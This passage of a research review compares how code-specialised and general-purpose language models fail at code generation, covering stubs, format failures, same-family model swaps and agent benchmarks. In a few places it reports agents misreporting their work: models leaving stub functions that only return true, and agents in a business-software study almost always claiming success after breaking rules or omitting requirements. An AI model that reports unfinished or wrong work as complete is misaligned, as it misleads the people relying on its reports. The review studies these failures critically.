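The general-purpose models differed from one another far more than the two Qwen models did. Missing imports made up 93.2% of the C++ compile errors from Gemini-2.0-Flash, but only one of the 102 from GPT-oss-120b. Asking the models to reason step by step also reduced the share of missing imports in C++, from 56.6% to 40.7%. A difference between how one code model and one general model fail may therefore have nothing to do with specialisation.

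### Different code models, different failures

*SCICODEPILE* (Sun, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 tasks drawn from scientific software, each with tests. The best model, GPT-5.4-mini, solved 12.3% of them on the first attempt. For the StarCoder2 models, 85% to 87% of the failures were syntax errors. These are base models, and they had to write a program from a description.

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder more often wrote code that parsed but crashed when it first ran. Most errors from CodeLlama and the general-purpose GPT-4o came later, during the tests. So the four families of code-specialised models had three different failure profiles, one of which resembled GPT-4o's. The StarCoder2 results also show that the effect of a lack of instruction training could easily be mistaken for an effect of specialisation.

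GPT-5, another general-purpose model, stood out for failures that Sun and colleagues call missing fields in the generated implementation. They discuss these failures alongside the need for structurally complete code, but the label could also cover answers that lacked something the grading program expected, which would be a format failure.

In a separate test, the models had to continue an existing file. The researchers noticed that instruction-trained models tended to stop early. In one example, the file used three error classes that it had not yet defined. The model finished the current function and stopped without defining any of them.

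When Chang and colleagues asked instruct models to fill in a single missing line, the models often wrote too much, the opposite of stopping early. The highest scorer on the file-continuation test, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, is also an instruct model, so early stopping can't be a fixed trait of such models.

### Stubs and missing components

Counting stubs measures omissions more directly. Mahmud and colleagues tested four code-specialised models: OpenCoder, DeepCoder and two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. All are very small, with between 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. They tested no general model for comparison, and a small one might have left just as many stubs.

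The models wrote 5,145 functions. The stub rate was 27.8% with a plain prompt and 28.5% with a prompt that asked for secure code, but OpenCoder's rates were 40.9% and 49.2%. The script that identified the stubs probably counted too many, because in a sample of 100 functions it flagged 60, while two human annotators flagged 43 and 57.

The models had to go straight from a section of a requirements document to code, without the design work in which developers decide on the data types and how the functions fit together. Mahmud and colleagues suggest that this could explain both the stubs and the many undefined types, but they didn't test it.

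Functions that had a body could still be incomplete. Each model explained its reasoning before writing a function, and some explanations mentioned a check, such as validating the input. A pattern search found no check of any kind in 66.5% of the functions with such explanations under the plain prompt, and in 50.1% under the security prompt. One function was supposed to validate a website's HTML, and its explanation named libraries for the job, but the body contained only comments and `return true`.

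On HumanEval, Zhang and colleagues found no clear divide between code-specialised and general-purpose models in how often they began with a placeholder comment. Among the code-specialised models, Seed-Coder-8B never did, while GrammarCoder-1.5B did 79.9% of the time. The general-purpose Gemma4-4B did 38.4% of the time. A placeholder comment doesn't always mean the code is missing. When the researchers stopped Gemma4-4B from writing these comments, its pass rate rose by only 1.8 percentage points, which could be chance.

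*RealBench* (2026) measures missing parts more directly. Its researchers gave six models the requirements for 61 Python projects, with diagrams of the classes, functions and methods to write. They then counted how many of these components appeared in the output. The only code-specialised model was Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The table gives the lowest and highest completion rates across four groups of projects, from small to large:

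| How the model wrote the project | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Qwen3-235B (general) | GPT-4o (general) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 35–63% | 32–69% | 53–97% |
| One file at a time | 80–93% | 78–97% | 87–100% |
| One file at a time, with related files in the prompt | 21–47% | 60–81% | 81–92% |

With the first two methods, the code model was about level with a general model more than 30 times its size. Working file by file made its projects far more complete without any change in training. But it fell well behind the general model when the researchers added related files to the prompt. As in the 212-commit study, the smaller code model did badly with longer prompts. The cause could be its size, its training or the way the researchers cut prompts that were too long.

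A high completion rate doesn't mean the components work. On the smallest projects, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote 93% of the components when it worked file by file, but its code passed only 29% of the tests.

### Tasks that every model failed

In *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025) ran six models on 865 tasks from four benchmarks and examined the 114 tasks that all six failed. Qwen3-Coder was the only code-specialised model. The most common problem was a flawed or incomplete algorithm, which they recorded 67 times. They also found 45 cases where models mistook the task for a more familiar one, 42 formatting mistakes and 29 mishandled edge cases. Some tasks had more than one of these problems.

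One task was to write a program that converts the files in a directory. All six models handled the top-level files but ignored the subfolders. Other failures were partly due to the benchmark's vague instructions and strict tests. For instance, some tests rejected column names that the models had reasonably assumed.

Since every model failed these tasks, the categories describe weaknesses that Qwen3-Coder shares with the general models. The tasks that only one model failed are more useful for finding differences. There were 97 of them:

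| Model | Tasks that only this model failed |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44 |
| Mistral-3.2-24B | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4 |

Qwen3-Coder failed four tasks that every other model solved. It should have failed more of them if code training had given it a serious weakness of its own. But the tasks are mostly short and self-contained, and Sharifloo and colleagues didn't sort these 97 failures by kind.

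### How categories hide omissions

These studies classify errors too differently for their counts to be combined. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) groups errors by the type that Python reports. If a model leaves out a method, a test that calls it will produce an `AttributeError`. If the model leaves out the step that filters out negative scores, the test will probably produce an `AssertionError`, as it would if the filter wrongly removed zero. The scheme therefore puts the two omissions in different categories and groups the missing filter with an incorrect one.

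The mix of errors also depends heavily on the tasks. The researchers found no syntax errors among 25,705 errors from seven models, including the code-specialised Codestral and Qwen2.5-Coder. With the same models, assertion errors made up 71.8% of the failures on ClassEval, a benchmark of specially written exercises, but on classes from real projects they made up 5.3% for older code and 17.6% for newer code.

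Other schemes require a judgement about which category matters most. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation*, analysed 446 complete projects written by general-purpose models and gave each failure one main category. They found that 17.2% of failures kept the tests from running and the rest came later. One model's version of the mapping library Folium lacked the `add_to` method, which led to crashes. Pan and colleagues classed this as a failure of non-functional quality, such as poor robustness, but calling it a missing feature would be just as reasonable.

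Recording only the first or main error can also bias a comparison against code-specialised models. Suppose a general-purpose model and a code-specialised model each omit a requirement in 20 of 100 programs. The general model's programs fail to compile 30% of the time and the code model's 10%, and compile errors are equally common in programs with and without an omission. A researcher who records a compile error and looks no further will find about 14 omissions from the general model and 18 from the code model. The code model will seem to omit more requirements only because more of its programs compile. To avoid this, researchers would need to check every requirement in every program, including those that don't compile.

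## Comparing code and general models from the same family

Many of the comparisons so far can mislead because they compare a code-specialised model with general-purpose models from other companies, which also differed in size and age. In *Cross-Task Benchmarking and Evaluation of General-Purpose and Code-Specific Large Language Models* (2025), CodeLlama-34B beat the best general-purpose model by 4.8 to 11.7 points on tests of knowledge, common sense and school mathematics. The researchers suggest that exposure to code helps a model reason in ordinary language. But the general models they name have 7 or 8 billion parameters and CodeLlama-34B has 34 billion, so size alone could explain the result.

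Much of this problem goes away when researchers compare siblings, which are models that one developer built on the same design but trained for different purposes. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, for example, share an architecture and a size. A researcher can swap one for the other without changing the prompts, software or coding problems. This is the closest thing to a controlled test of specialisation short of training two copies of a model.

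Code and general models from the same family still differ in more than their training on code. Qwen2.5-Coder trained on over 5.5 trillion tokens, of which 70% were code, 20% text and 10% mathematics, according to *Parameter-Efficient Multi-Task Fine-Tuning in Code-Related Tasks* (2026). It therefore had more training of every kind than the general model it was built from. Each model also had its own instruction training, which can change a model a great deal. *Compressed code* (2026) reports that the probability Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B gave to programming keywords fell from 0.121 in the base version to 0.0003 in the instruct version. Comparing two models from the same family therefore tests everything the developer did to make the code model. That is useful to someone choosing between the two, but it can't isolate the effect of training on code.

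### Four roles in one pipeline

In *MapCoder-Lite*, Lee, Cho and Choi (2025) made an unusually detailed model swap using MapCoder, a system that divides a programming-contest problem among four roles, each filled by a language model. The retrieval role recalls similar problems and names a suitable algorithm. The planning role writes a step-by-step plan, the coding role turns the plan into a program, and the debugging role revises the program if it fails the sample tests. The retrieval and planning roles must answer in XML, whose tags mark each part of the text so that the software can pass it on.

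The researchers ran this pipeline on three sets of contest problems, first with the general Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in every role and then with its coder sibling. They scored the programs with hidden tests:

| Problem set | General: solved | Coder: solved | General: format failures | Coder: format failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xCodeEval (106) | 14 (13.21%) | 9 (8.49%) | 29 | 44 |
| APPS (150) | 9 (6.00%) | about 4 (2.49%) | 30 | 66 |
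| CodeContests (165) | 10 (6.06%) | 9 (5.45%) | 59 | 77 |

(The coder's APPS score doesn't correspond to a whole number of problems, since 2.49% of 150 is 3.7.)

The gap on xCodeEval is only five problems, although it looks large as a percentage. Two equally good models attempting 106 problems each would show a gap this wide by chance at least a quarter of the time. On CodeContests, the gap is one problem. Across the three sets, however, the general model had 118 format failures in 421 problems and the coder had 187, a difference far too large to attribute to chance.

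Format failures could explain about two-fifths of the accuracy gap between the general model and the coder on xCodeEval. Lee and colleagues count a format failure when a model omits or misplaces the required tags, which halts the run. They don't say whether the count is per problem, but a halted run should contribute only one failure. On that reading, the general model solved 14 of the 77 xCodeEval problems where the run continued, and the coder solved 9 of 62. If the coder had made only 29 format failures, as the general model did, and had solved the 15 recovered problems at the same rate as the other 62, it would have closed about two problems of the five-problem gap. The same calculation across all three sets accounts for six or seven of the 11 problems that separate the models.

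These are rough estimates. The 15 extra failures could account for anywhere from none to all of the five-problem gap, depending on how many fell on problems the code model could otherwise have solved.

### Swapping one role at a time

Lee and colleagues also put the coder into single roles and left the general model in the others. They then repeated the exercise after fine-tuning both models for each role, using small sets of added weights. The table gives the number of the 106 xCodeEval problems that each combination solved, worked out from the published percentages:

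| Roles given to the coder | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 30 |
| Retrieval | 13 | 23 |
| Planning | 11 | 25 |
| Coding | 11 | 26 |
| Debugging | 13 | 25 |
| All four | 9 | 20 |

Every swap lowered the score, even in the coding role, where the coder should have had its best chance. The XML format can't explain that loss, because the coding role returns plain Python. The pattern of losses before fine-tuning also doesn't suggest that XML was the main cause, since the retrieval role has the most elaborate format and giving it to the coder lowered the score by only one problem.

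Lee and colleagues conclude that the coder lacks the contextual reasoning and adaptability that these roles need. Losses of one to three problems are weak evidence for this conclusion. The losses after fine-tuning are larger, at four to seven problems for a single role, but technical choices had effects of similar size. The general model's score without debugging ranged from 18 to 24 when the researchers varied the size of the added weights.

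The ten-problem gap between the fully fine-tuned versions is harder to dismiss, but chance would still produce such a gap about one time in ten if the two models had attempted separate sets of equally hard problems. Both attempted the same problems, so a paired comparison could be much more decisive. If the general model solved every problem the coder solved and ten more, chance would be a very poor explanation. The published results don't include how many problems both models solved.

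Format failures probably don't explain this later gap. Fine-tuning eliminated them for the general model on all three sets, and it cut the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B's failures on xCodeEval from 94 to zero. But Lee and colleagues give no count for the fine-tuned coder, so some of its format failures may have remained.

The training data may also have favoured the general model. Larger models wrote the examples for retrieval and debugging, but the general Qwen2.5-7B wrote those for planning and coding, after feedback from a larger model. A model should learn more easily from text that it wrote. The final training losses fit this explanation. The coder's loss was higher than the general model's by 0.10 for planning and 0.05 for coding, but by only 0.02 for retrieval and 0.01 for debugging. This can't be the whole explanation, because the retrieval swap caused the largest drop in problems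 solved after fine-tuning.

The researchers also report no score for the coder working alone. The general model solved 20 xCodeEval problems when they asked it directly for a program, six more than it solved in the untuned pipeline. The coder might have done even better when asked directly, in which case the results would reflect the effect of the pipeline rather than programming ability.

General models can also fail badly in this pipeline. The newer Qwen3-4B solved 24 problems alone but only four in an untuned version of the pipeline without the debugging role. Llama-3.1-8B, which had 94 format failures, solved none. Format failures are therefore not limited to code-specialised models, although the Qwen coder had more of them than its general-purpose counterpart.

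One of the paper's examples is a plan that the general model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote before fine-tuning. The plan omitted the problem's requirements that the input be even and greater than 2. A program that followed it faithfully would have been incomplete, whether the general or the code-specialised model wrote it.

### Mathematical rules in a single attempt

A much larger comparison also favoured the general model. In *FindStatBench*, Dan (2026) gave 11 models 2,329 tasks from a public combinatorics database. In 1,993 of the tasks, the program must compute a whole number from an object, such as the number of parts in a sum. In the other 336, it must turn one object into another, such as the sum 4 + 2 into 2 + 2 + 1 + 1, whose terms count how many of the original parts are larger than 0, 1, 2 and 3. For each task, the model saw a description and up to five examples, and wrote one program without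 running it. Dan tested the programs on 5.52 million hidden examples.

| | Qwen3-235B (general) | Qwen3-Coder-480B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden examples correct | 46.4% | 39.9% |
| Correct, whole-number tasks | 57.2% | 53.0% |
| Correct, object-to-object tasks | 40.7% | 32.8% |
| Tasks with every example correct | 880 | 811 |
| Tasks with some examples correct | 849 | 983 |
| Tasks with no example correct | 600 | 535 |
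| Syntax errors | 77 | 78 |

The general model scored 6.5 points higher on hidden examples, although the code model has twice as many parameters. The gap is well outside the random variation Dan measured, which was about 1.3 points when Qwen3-235B repeated a sample of the tasks. But tasks with many hidden examples count for more in the 6.5-point gap. When every task counts equally and only perfect programs get credit, the gap is 3.0 points.

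Dan reports that ten of the 11 models produced executable code on at least 99.3% of tasks. "Executable" must have a loose meaning here, because the general-purpose gpt-oss-20b has a rate of 100% but also 805 syntax errors. Syntax errors were equally common in the two Qwen models, at only about 3% of tasks, so their difference in accuracy comes almost entirely from what their valid programs computed.

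The code model also failed in a slightly different way. Of the tasks it didn't solve completely, 65% had a program that was right on some examples, compared with 59% for the general model. These partly correct programs may have omitted a special case or used a wrong rule that happens to give the right results on simple objects, but Dan didn't sort them by cause. The code model also had fewer programs that got everything wrong, so its work could be described as either more often incomplete or less often useless.

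Dan suggests that code training may favour tasks with whole-number answers, since the code model's accuracy on object-to-object tasks was 0.62 times its accuracy on the others. But the general-purpose Llama-3.3-70B had the same ratio. The code model's weakness also varied by task. It led on plane partitions, a kind of stacked arrangement of numbers (91.6% to 83.1%), and trailed on lattices (15.4% to 32.4%).

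These models are less closely related than the Qwen2.5 pair because they differ in size. Dan also ran them through a hosting company that doesn't disclose how far it compresses each model. The prompts may matter even more. On a sample of 199 tasks, Qwen3-235B got 63.1% of hidden examples right with no worked examples in the prompt, but 49.1% with five. This 14-point drop is more than twice the gap between the code and general models, though three tasks account for most of the drop on the object-to-object tasks. Dan didn't repeat the test with the code model.

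### Small models and short functions

At the smallest sizes, one code model had a huge lead. McAndrews (2026), in *Feedback Over Form*, ran models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on a laptop, giving them problems from HumanEval and a similar set called MBPP. Some models worked alone. Others worked in a pipeline where one model wrote a program, the software ran it against the tests, and a model revised it if it failed. These are averages over five runs:

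| Setup | HumanEval (164) | MBPP (427) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B alone | 46.7% | 59.9% |
| Best pipeline of general models | 59.9% | 67.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B alone | 81.5% | 69.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, revising its own work | 85.1% | 71.9% |

The code model working alone solved about 35 more problems than the best general pipeline on HumanEval, but only about eight more on MBPP, even though MBPP is a much larger set and also consists of short Python functions.

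McAndrews also measured how often revision broke a working program, which is one way complete code can become incomplete. The software prompted the models to revise programs even after they had passed. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B broke 19 of its 132 working programs, or 14%, while the three general pipelines broke between 43% and 62% of theirs. The code model's 132 initial successes probably included harder problems than the 69 to 78 that the general models solved, so its low rate is unlikely to be due to easier programs.

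But all three general pipelines used the same model for revision, Llama-3.2-3B. The figures therefore compare one code model with one general model from another company, and each comes from a single run. The code model's general counterpart, Qwen2.5-3B, appeared only in some early experiments with ordinary text. The closest match in the coding tests was Qwen2.5-1.5B, which wrote 69 working programs at the first attempt in one run. It has half as many parameters as the code model, so comparing the two can't show how much of the difference comes from code training.

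### Scripts for sensor data

*LLM-assisted Agentic Edge Intelligence Framework* (Dehury, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer process. The system writes programs for edge devices, small computers that handle data near the sensors that collect it. A model reads a sample of the data and proposes useful analyses as a list in JSON, another structured text format. It then writes a Python script for each analysis. The software runs each script on the sample and returns any error to the model, which has two chances to fix it. Scripts that pass are run on the full data.

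The researchers ran eight models ten times on each of four datasets: air quality, temperature and humidity, wind, and soil. Three code-specialised models (DeepSeek-Coder, CodeGemma and Qwen2.5-Coder) got more scripts to the final stage than the general-purpose Mistral and Phi-3. DeepSeek-Coder ranked first on most datasets. On the wind data, it proposed 50 analyses and finished with 31 usable scripts.

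The other results don't divide as clearly between code and general-purpose models. The general-purpose Gemma 3, the second-smallest of the eight models with 4 billion parameters, came second for finished scripts on several datasets. It also had the highest share of scripts that passed validation on three of the four datasets, with 60.6% for air quality, 72.2% for soil and 72.7% for temperature and humidity. CodeLlama had the highest share for wind, at 60%, but it wrote no scripts for air quality or soil because it returned an empty or badly formatted task list. The general-purpose Llama 3.1 stopped one stage later for similar reasons.

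Counting finished scripts favours a model that proposes many analyses, which partly explains how DeepSeek-Coder finished more scripts than Gemma 3 despite a lower pass rate. Speed may also matter. The models ran on a server without a graphics processor, and each request during validation had a 120-second limit, so a slow model could fail a task that it might have finished with more time. The validator looked for crashes and badly formatted output, so a script that ignored half of its assigned analysis could pass.

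No pair consists of closely related models. Even CodeLlama and Llama 3.1 come from different generations of Llama. Dehury and colleagues propose using a general model to choose the analyses and a code model to write the scripts. The model swaps in MapCoder don't support that division of labour, since the pipeline did slightly worse when the code model did only the coding.

### Qwen3-Coder-Next and its general sibling

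Qwen3-Coder-Next and Qwen3-Next form a better-matched pair, with the same base model and the same 80 billion parameters. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* compares them on 20 tests, of which 11 involve code:

| Test | What the model does | Qwen3-Next | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalPlus | Writes short functions | 89.00 | 86.56 |
| MultiPL-E | Writes functions in several languages | 89.00 | 88.23 |
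| CRUXEval | Predicts what code does | 94.81 | 95.88 |
| LiveCodeBench | Solves contest problems | 51.79 | 58.93 |
| OJBench | Solves contest problems | 20.04 | 23.01 |
| Codeforces (rating) | Solves contest problems | 1875 | 2100 |
| FullStackBench, English | Does varied development tasks | 62.30 | 60.58 |
| FullStackBench, Chinese | Does varied development tasks | 59.22 | 57.38 |
| Spider | Writes database queries | 82.50 | 83.66 |
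| BIRD-SQL | Writes database queries | 66.62 | 63.56 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Edits code in several languages | 52.90 | 66.20 |

The code model leads on six tests and the general model on five, but the general model never leads by more than about 3 points. The code model's largest leads are on contest problems and on editing existing code. Code training doesn't seem to have improved results on short functions, perhaps because both models already solve nearly all of them.

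The code and general models score almost the same on five tests of general knowledge and reasoning, differing by at most 1.25 points. On all four sets of competition mathematics, the code model scores 6 to 16 points higher. It scored 83.07 on the 2025 AIME, an American school competition, while the general model scored 69.64. The Qwen Team believes that skill in reasoning about code carries over to mathematics, although extra code was only one part of its training recipe.

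These results come from the developer and include only scores, not a breakdown of how the models failed. The published comparison with Qwen3-Next also leaves out instruction following and long agentic tasks, where unfinished work would be easiest to see.

### What might separate the results

Code specialisation doesn't have to harm mathematics or planning. Qwen3-Coder-Next beat its general sibling on contest programming and competition mathematics, although the MapCoder and FindStatBench results alone would suggest that code models are weak in these areas. Performance doesn't vary consistently with model size. The code models did well with 3 billion parameters, but badly with 7 billion in MapCoder and 480 billion on FindStatBench. The 14-billion-parameter coder that Nogueira and colleagues tested had far fewer compile errors than its general sibling.

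Trouble with output formats convincingly explains part of one result, but it isn't general to code models. *Small Language Models for Smart Data Model Classification at the Edge* (2026) gives code models' extensive exposure to structured output as a reason to test them on tasks that use JSON. MapCoder provides evidence against such an advantage for XML, and CodeLlama's empty or invalid task lists also count against it. However, three other code models handled JSON well enough to finish more scripts than most of the general models. Later code models may also have less trouble, because the Qwen Team trained Qwen3-Coder-Next on many tool formats and penalised invalid commands.

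Prompts can change the ranking too. *LLMs in Code Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) found that neither code-specific nor general models were consistently better. The two groups did about equally well when the prompt contained no examples, but when it contained a few, every code-specific model did worse than its general counterpart on one of the tasks.

The model's generation and training recipe explain more of the pattern. The Qwen Team's comparison also includes Qwen3-Coder-480B, the older code model that lost on FindStatBench. On LiveCodeBench, it scored 44.93, the newer general Qwen3-Next scored 51.79, and the still newer Qwen3-Coder-Next scored 58.93. Scores rise in the same order on the other two contest tests and CRUXEval, and Alibaba released the models in that order. So, as with the Qwen models' placeholder rates, whether specialisation appears to help depends on which generations one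 compares. However, Qwen3-Coder-480B beat the newer Qwen3-Next at editing code and on Spider.

The comparison also depends on how closely the models are matched. The code model's largest advantage, on HumanEval, was over general models that were smaller or from other families. Within the same family, the scores are closer, and either type can score higher. On *CodeSimpleQA* (2025), a test of factual knowledge about computing, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B scored 20.1 and the general Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 17.8.

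In these data, code-specialised models are sometimes more reliable than their general siblings and sometimes less. The data can't be used to estimate an average effect of code training, because there are only a few pairs, nearly all from Alibaba, and each was tested on different tasks. They are even weaker evidence about omissions, since none of these studies checked programs requirement by requirement. The best-supported difference in how siblings fail is still the 187 format failures against 118 in MapCoder, from one pair of 7-billion-parameter models. In a pipeline like MapCoder, a missing tag can end the run before the model has written any code.

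## Failures in agents that work through a whole task

An agent that works through a task over many steps can notice what is missing along the way, but it also has new ways to leave the job unfinished. It may stop early, repeat one command until it runs out of turns, or edit only one file when three needed changes.

### An early comparison that depended on two games

The idea that agents need good instruction training more than code training drew support from a 2023 benchmark. In *AgentBench*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested 27 models in eight settings, including a Linux command line, a database, an online shop, a card game of strategy, and puzzles in which the player works out a strange story by asking yes-or-no questions. For the overall score, they divided each result by the average of all the models on that task, then averaged the eight. GPT-4 led with 4.01. These four open models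 scored far lower:

| Model | Overall | Shopping | Card game | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B (general) | 0.77 | 25.3 | 26.4 | 0.0 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 0.56 | 43.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Vicuna-13B (general) | 0.93 | 41.7 | 0.1 | 8.0 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 0.96 | 52.1 | 8.4 | 0.7 |

Liu and colleagues concluded that code training seemed to help with fairly fixed procedures, such as shopping, but might harm general thinking, since the CodeLlama models did worse at the card game. Vicuna-13B shares its base model with Llama-2-13B, but its developers trained it on people's conversations with ChatGPT and GPT-4. It nearly matched CodeLlama-34B, a code model more than twice its size. This suggested that better conversations might make up for a lack of code training and a smaller size, and that instruction training might be what weak agents lacked.

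The scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Vicuna had no special code training, yet it shows the same pattern as CodeLlama-13B, with a high shopping score and almost nothing in the card game. The card game test had only 20 matches. Across all models, 38.5% of runs of the game ended because of an invalid format, so a score of zero need not mean poor strategy. Without the card game, CodeLlama-13B would lead Llama-2-13B by 0.64 to 0.56.

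Vicuna's overall score depends just as heavily on the puzzles, where most models scored close to zero. Without the puzzles, it would score 0.74, below Llama-2-13B's 0.88 and far below CodeLlama-34B's 1.07.

### More tasks solved, but more incomplete solutions

A much larger comparison appeared in November 2025. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Compass*, collected 2,000 tasks based on real changes to GitHub projects, covering eight kinds of work and ten programming languages. They gave ten models one attempt at each task in the SWE-Agent harness, and ran five of them again in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. These are the average scores of those five, in percent:

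| Model | SWE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (general) | 31.8 | 32.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 27.2 | 21.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 20.7 | 21.6 |
| Qwen3-235B (general) | 18.8 | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (general) | 16.5 | 9.8 |

In SWE-Agent, both Qwen coders scored higher than the general Qwen model. The larger coder's lead of 8.4 points is far too big to be chance. The smaller coder's 1.9-point lead could be chance, but that coder has only about an eighth as many parameters as the general model. Specialisation didn't guarantee a good result, though, as SWE-agent-LM-32B, a model made for this harness, came last of the ten models with 14.7%.

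The researchers then sampled 600 failed SWE-Agent runs from each of three models. Claude Sonnet 4 used the record of each run to assign it one main cause from a list. It assigned "incomplete solution and side effects" to 42% of Qwen3-Coder-480B's failures, 32.7% of Claude Sonnet 4's and about 29% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between Qwen3-Coder and Claude only about one time in a thousand. Xu and colleagues interpret this kind of failure as a weakness in designing a solution from end to end.

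These are shares of failures, and the models failed at different rates. Multiplying each share by the model's failure rate gives a rough figure for all tasks:

| | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks failed | 72.8% | 68.2% | 77.6% |
| Incomplete or with side effects, share of failures | 42% | 32.7% | about 29% |
| Incomplete or with side effects, share of all tasks | about 31% | about 22% | 22–23% |

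So the code model's figure is still higher after the conversion. With its own failure rate but Claude's mix of causes, its figure would have been 24%. Most of the gap therefore comes from the different mix of causes, and only a little from the higher failure rate.

The estimates are rough partly because two kinds of task don't have pass-or-fail scores. Questions about code are scored by the share of a checklist that the answer covers, and test-writing tasks by the share of lines that the tests run. Averaging only the other six kinds changes neither model's estimate by more than half a point.

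### What the label can't show

The judge was one of the models being tested, and it may have described its own failures differently from those of others. Simple favouritism doesn't fit the results well, because the judge gave this label to Gemini even less often than to itself. But it could still have systematically misread Qwen3-Coder's runs. Xu and colleagues cite 87% agreement between AI judges and human experts, but that figure comes from an earlier study, which didn't test these labels. Disagreement on 13% of runs would be enough to produce a 9-point gap if the errors mostly went one way.

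Besides omissions, the label covers fixes that treat a symptom and leave the cause, and changes that break existing features, open security holes or damage data. Missing edge cases belong to another category, inadequate testing, which accounted for 20.8% of Claude's failures. If an agent wrote `top_scores` and forgot the negative numbers, the judge could reasonably have chosen either label. It had to choose only one per run, so a run that both missed a requirement and broke something else counted once.

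For the question of specialisation, the main limitation is that the analysis included no general-purpose Qwen model. The data only show a difference between Qwen3-Coder and two models from other companies. The general-purpose Qwen3-235B failed about 81% of the tasks. If more than 38% of those failures were incomplete solutions or side effects, it had such failures on a larger share of all tasks than Qwen3-Coder did. Since 38% lies between the shares for Claude and Qwen3-Coder, it is quite possible that the code model left fewer tasks incomplete than Qwen3-235B.

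### Missing places and missing logic

People who examine failed attempts can separate these kinds of failure better than a single label does. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a part of SWE-bench that engineers had checked. Each model attempted each task three times using mini-SWE-agent, a harness that offers little more than a command line, and 243 of the 900 attempts failed. Three of the researchers compared the failed patches with the original programmers' fixes, traced the agents' steps, and labelled the earliest mistake that led to each failure.

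They distinguish two kinds of incomplete fix:

- **Incomplete scope** means that the agent never inspected or changed some of the places that needed an edit. One task required a new parameter in every class for database constraints in the web framework Django. The models updated the main classes but missed one in a separate directory for the PostgreSQL database.
- **Incomplete logic** means that the agent edited the right place but overlooked an edge case or a related behaviour. In the astronomy library Astropy, Claude added support for extra header rows when the program writes a table. It didn't change the code that reads tables, which then took the new headers for data and crashed.

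The boundary between missed places and missed cases isn't always clear, since the untouched reading code could also count as a missed place. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. An agent that misses places needs to search the project better, while one that misses cases needs to reason more carefully about code it has already found.

Incomplete scope accounted for 17 failures, and incomplete logic for at least 45, judging by the published counts for each model. Together, they make up at least about a quarter of the failures and about 7% of all attempts. All three models are general-purpose, so a model doesn't have to be specialised for code to make these omissions.

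At least 23 more failures involved a wrong strategy, often one with side effects. The SWE-Compass judge would probably have given many of these the same label as the incomplete fixes. Qwen3-Coder's excess could therefore consist partly or even mainly of changes that did too much.

Jiang and colleagues also judged that in 40 cases the patch was reasonable and the tests were too strict. One bug report described a crash with a `TypeError`. The agents handled that error, but the hidden tests also required them to handle a `ValueError`, which the report never mentioned. Such a patch is incomplete by the standard of the tests, but it does everything the user asked. The SWE-Compass judge had no category for overly strict tests. It was told that the agent's solution was wrong and asked to find the flaw, so it might well have attributed such a failure to an incomplete solution.

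### Taking working code for a finished task

Agents can also leave out a requirement and then report that the job is done. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) tested two general-purpose models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 20 scenarios of increasing difficulty. The agents ran parts of a fictional company with Odoo, a business program that handles orders, stock and staff. They received a request and a list of company rules, and had to write and run code to carry out the request. A checking program then compared the final database with the correct result.

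Claude reliably scored above 80% on the easy scenarios, such as creating a customer's order. When the agents had to handle more decisions and constraints at once, they began to break rules. In one task, the agent gave a wrong answer. It could order only from American suppliers, and the database recorded each supplier's country, but its code looked for words such as "American" and "Northern" in the company names. In another, the failure was an omission. The agent ignored the rule that an employee's days off had to be consecutive and split them up.

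The agents almost always reported success, whatever had gone wrong. Ivanov and colleagues attribute this to uneven feedback. A misspelled field name produces an error message at once, but Odoo accepts a broken company rule without an error. They suggest that training makes the problem worse, since tests and error messages teach a model to treat a task as finished once the code runs.

If this explanation is right, models with more training on code and tests should be more overconfident. The study can't show whether they are, because it included no code-specialised model and didn't vary the training. In Mehta and Chen's experiment, the model checked its work more after reinforcement learning against hidden tests, which suggests the opposite.

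### When the harness is part of the failure

Qwen3-Coder-480B scored 5.3 points lower in Claude Code than in SWE-Agent, which left it almost level with the 30-billion-parameter coder. Its score for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) fell from 24.1% to 12.1%. Two general-purpose models also scored lower in Claude Code, Qwen3-235B by 4.1 points and DeepSeek-V3 by 6.7, while the smaller coder gained slightly. Sensitivity to the harness therefore doesn't distinguish code models from general ones. Anthropic designed Claude Code around its own models, which may be why Claude Sonnet 4 lost nothing there.

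The kind of failure can depend on the harness even when the success rate barely changes. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 on 50 command-line tasks in three harnesses. Each model's success rate varied by at most 8 percentage points across harnesses. In the Goose harness, neither model submitted a plausible but wrong solution that it had accepted as correct, and both tended to stop when stuck. In OpenHands, the two models submitted 6 and 8 such solutions, and each ran out of turns on 6 tasks.

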